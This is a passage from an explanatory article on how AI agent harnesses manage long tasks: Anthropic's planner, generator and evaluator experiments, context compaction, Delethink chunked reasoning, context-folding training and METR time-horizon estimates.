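The engineer then tried to make the harness cheaper. Removing many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one at a time. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and the engineer removed the sprints first.

The planner stayed because without it the generator started building with no plan and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it now reviewed the finished build instead of every sprint.

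The new test was to build a program for composing and mixing music in a web browser. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without the sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed. The evaluator then found that several central features appeared on the screen but didn't work. For example, users couldn't drag a clip along the timeline. At the second review, the record button still didn't capture sound. The final program worked well enough for the engineer to make a short piece of music, but it was far from a professional tool.

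| | 2025 | 2026, first version | 2026, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Specification | Feature list | Planner's specification, with criteria for each sprint | Planner's specification |
| Work at one time | One feature | One feature | The whole application |
| Context | Reset after each session | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
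| Check | Pass or fail status for each feature | Separate evaluator after each sprint | Separate evaluator after the build |

The parts that made up for weaknesses in long sessions were removed first, which fits the experiments on long contexts. The planner makes decisions that the request left open, and the evaluator finds faults that the generator missed, so both can help even a model that handles long contexts well. But with Opus 4.6, the engineer found that the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably, though still useful for the hardest parts of a build.

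These are a developer's uncontrolled case reports about its own products. The engineer doesn't report building the music program with Opus 4.6 and sprints, or with Opus 4.5 and no sprints. The run shows that a job of this size had become possible without sprints, but not whether sprints would still have improved the result.

### Keeping the full record outside the context

Developers no longer have to build every kind of context management themselves. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes three tools that Anthropic offers with its models. The first is compaction, which starts by default at 150,000 tokens. The second deletes old search results and file contents but keeps a record that the model requested them. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The third is a memory tool that lets the model save notes for use in later sessions.

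In He's example, an agent compares eight reviews of research on ageing, each about 41,000 tokens long. The agent can reread any review, so the harness can safely delete the text from the context. The agent should write its conclusions from the reviews in its notes.

All of these tools require choosing what to keep, and it is hard to know which details a later step will need. The system in *Scaling Managed Agents* therefore stores the complete log of a session outside the context. The harness can retrieve any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, so it can recover details that a summary leaves out.

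In a recursive language model, the model chooses how to split a long input, so nobody has to choose the pieces in advance. The text is stored as data in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it or cut it into pieces. It can also send a piece to another model call and use the answer. An ordinary model can work this way without special training, but the result still depends on how well it divides the text and words its requests.

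### Reasoning in chunks of fixed size

Training can also make a model better at continuing after a reset. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, did this for the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. Normally all of that reasoning stays in the context. In their method, Delethink, the model reasons in chunks of at most $C$ tokens. At the end of each chunk, the harness deletes everything except the question $q$ and the last $m$ tokens, and the model continues from there. If $y_{l-1}$ is the text of the previous chunk, the next prompt is

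$$x_l = q \oplus y_{l-1}[-m:]$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two texts and $[-m:]$ means the last $m$ tokens. (The harness also keeps the first hundred tokens of reasoning, because they may contain a plan.)

Each chunk after the first has room for $C-m$ new tokens, so the model can write up to

$$C + (I-1)(C-m)$$

tokens in $I$ chunks. The main experiment used $C = 8{,}000$, $m = 4{,}000$ and five chunks, for a total of 24,000 tokens.

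The end of each chunk, whatever it contains, serves as the handoff note for the next. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only if its final answer was correct. If the end of a chunk left out something important, the next chunk was more likely to fail, so the model learned to write down what it would need.

Aghajohari and colleagues used Delethink to train a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems. They compared it with the same model trained in the ordinary way, with one continuous context and the same limit of 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model scored higher on three sets of competition problems, and about the same or slightly higher on science questions and programming. When allowed more than 24,000 tokens, the ordinary model stopped improving, but the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000.

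Splitting long reasoning into chunks also reduces computation. In an ordinary model, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. If attention over $n$ tokens takes $n^2$ units of computation, $nS$ tokens in one context take $n^2S^2$. With chunks of $n$ tokens, half of them carried over from the previous chunk, the same reasoning takes about $2S$ chunks at $n^2$ each, or $2n^2S$. For 96,000 tokens in chunks of 8,000, $S$ is 12 and attention takes a sixth as much computation. The total saving is smaller because the rest of the computation doesn't shrink in the same way. The researchers estimated that training at about this length would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip with chunks, compared with 27 months in one context. Below about 32,000 tokens, their method can be slower.

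With the same total budget, chunks of 4,000 tokens did almost as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 gave lower accuracy throughout training. The carried-over text was also shorter, so the experiment doesn't show which change lowered accuracy.

Larger models could reason in chunks without extra training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B scored about as well as they did in one context. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 in chunks and 159 without them, and Qwen3-30B solved 138 either way. This suggests that such models often repeat the facts they still need as they reason. The researchers couldn't afford to train models this large, so it's unknown how much training would help.

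They also looked for a task that would make the method fail, and chose crosswords. A solver needs all the words found so far, and these may not fit into the carried-over text. The untrained models remained competitive on small puzzles, but the crosswords showed the method's limits. The telecom agent that lost its diagnostic results had a more severe version of the same problem.

Without extra training, the small model did better on some maths problems when it worked in chunks than in one context, and it kept improving for longer with chunks of 4,000 tokens. This may be related to early wrapping-up. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that because the context always looks short, the model is less likely to end its reasoning, but they didn't test this explanation.

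### Training a model to choose its own subtasks

Delethink resets the context at a fixed length, even in the middle of a calculation. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose the boundaries. From its main thread, the agent uses a "branch" command to write instructions for a subtask and start working on it, and a "return" command to report the result. The harness then deletes the branch's work from the context and keeps only the report.

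A branch starts with the main thread so far in its context. The main thread stays short because earlier branches appear in it only as reports. In one example, the agent used four branches to search for a research publication. The full record was 107,000 tokens long, but the main context contained only 6,000.

The researchers tested the method with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on 150 research questions and 500 software repairs. One competing agent kept its full history in a context of up to 327,000 tokens. Another had 32,000 tokens and summarised its history whenever the context was full. The folding agent also had 32,000 tokens, with up to ten branches. All three agents received reinforcement learning on the same data. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

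| Method | Research, before training | Research, after training | Software, before training | Software, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summaries | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding, ordinary training | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Folding, special training | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, folding did worse on both the research and software tasks than keeping the full history. A model that can write a plan and call a tool may still split off subtasks at the wrong points or report the wrong information from them. With ordinary training, folding was slightly better on research and slightly worse on software.

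The special training penalized the agent when the main thread filled more than half of its limit with work that belonged in a branch, when a branch went beyond its assigned subtask (as judged by a small OpenAI model), and when a tool call failed. During ordinary training, which lacked these penalties, the share of runs on the research questions that finished within the limit fell from 81% to 74%, and the main thread grew from about 12,000 to 22,000 tokens. With the penalties, 94% of runs finished and the main thread shrank to under 8,000 tokens.

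After this training, the folding agent beat the full-history agent by 8 points on research but by only 0.6 on software, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. On the research questions, the folding agent made an average of 19.2 tool calls compared with 10.2, so part of its advantage may come from searching more. Its short context made room for those searches, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shorter context from the effect of the extra searches.

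A stronger model could still matter more than how an agent managed its context. GPT-5, with its full history and none of this training, solved 79.3% of the research questions and 71.8% of the software repairs. But when Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 easy questions into one request, folding's advantage grew with the number of questions. The agent used an average of 32.6 branches for 50 questions, although it had never needed more than ten in training.

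*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with this kind of training. A model's summaries determine what it reads later, so as it learns to summarise differently, the situations it learns from change, which can make training unstable. The method calculates separate training signals for summaries and for other actions, and penalises inconsistency with the full context. Shao, Miao and colleagues report stable training and a 5.19-fold speedup.

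Delethink and context folding move part of the harness into the model, but they don't eliminate splitting. In context folding, the agent still writes a specification for each subtask and a handoff note at the end. Users of context folding would no longer have to choose the step size, but they would have less opportunity to correct a note before the next step depends on it.

### Longer time horizons

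A common measure of how much work a model can do without help is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes widely shared estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates with much longer and more open-ended tasks. A time horizon measures human working time, so it isn't comparable with the four hours the harness took to build the music program.

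A model with a horizon of 27 hours would fail half the time on 27-hour tasks, so nobody could rely on it for them. Ord's curve for success rates can be used to estimate roughly how long a task the same model could complete more reliably. With $k = 0.6$, the value that fitted earlier agents, the model would complete tasks of about four hours 80% of the time, and tasks of about a minute and a half 99% of the time. Ord's analysis showed that the last figure is very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% reliability would take many more very short tasks.

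Splitting alone wouldn't solve this. The same curve gives a 91% chance of success for a one-hour task. If a 27-hour job were split into 27 independent steps, each as hard as a typical one-hour task, the chance that all of them succeed would be only about 7.5%. If a perfect check followed each step and the model could retry a failed step once, the chance would rise to about 80%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor typical, and checks aren't perfect. But they suggest that for a model with a long horizon, the main reason to split a job is to check and repeat parts of it.

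Measured horizons are also less precise than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty in the human completion times behind METR's horizons hardly changed the estimated speed of improvement. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

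Performance also depends on whether answers can be checked. METR found that it dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. The November update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America. In one example, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. A program can check only part of a manual. It can compare part names with a list, but it takes a reader to notice that the instructions are hard to follow.

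Time horizons also can't show how much splitting a model needs, because they measure the model together with its harness. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, but they call it an open problem to determine how much each contributes.

### Testing whether a split is still worthwhile

In some direct comparisons, newer models did as well or better with larger steps. GPT-5.2 did better on the harder checkers puzzles when each call covered many moves instead of one, and a final check helped GLM-5.2 on everyday jobs as much as subtasks did. Neither experiment used the strongest models of late 2026 or involved a long manual, so the results can't establish what those models need for tasks that do.

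When a new model comes out, the technical writer can test how much splitting it needs. The writer requests the manual in one call, in four calls of five sections, and in twenty calls of one section, several times each, keeping the outline, the list of shared facts and the final check the same. The writer then counts the contradictions, repeated instructions and missing warnings in each manual, and compares the lengths of the early and late sections to see whether the model cut the later ones short.

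If the single call does as well as the others, the writer can stop splitting but keep the fact list and the check. Removing those should be tested separately. If the writer changed everything at once and the manual got worse, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic's first attempt to simplify the harness had this problem.
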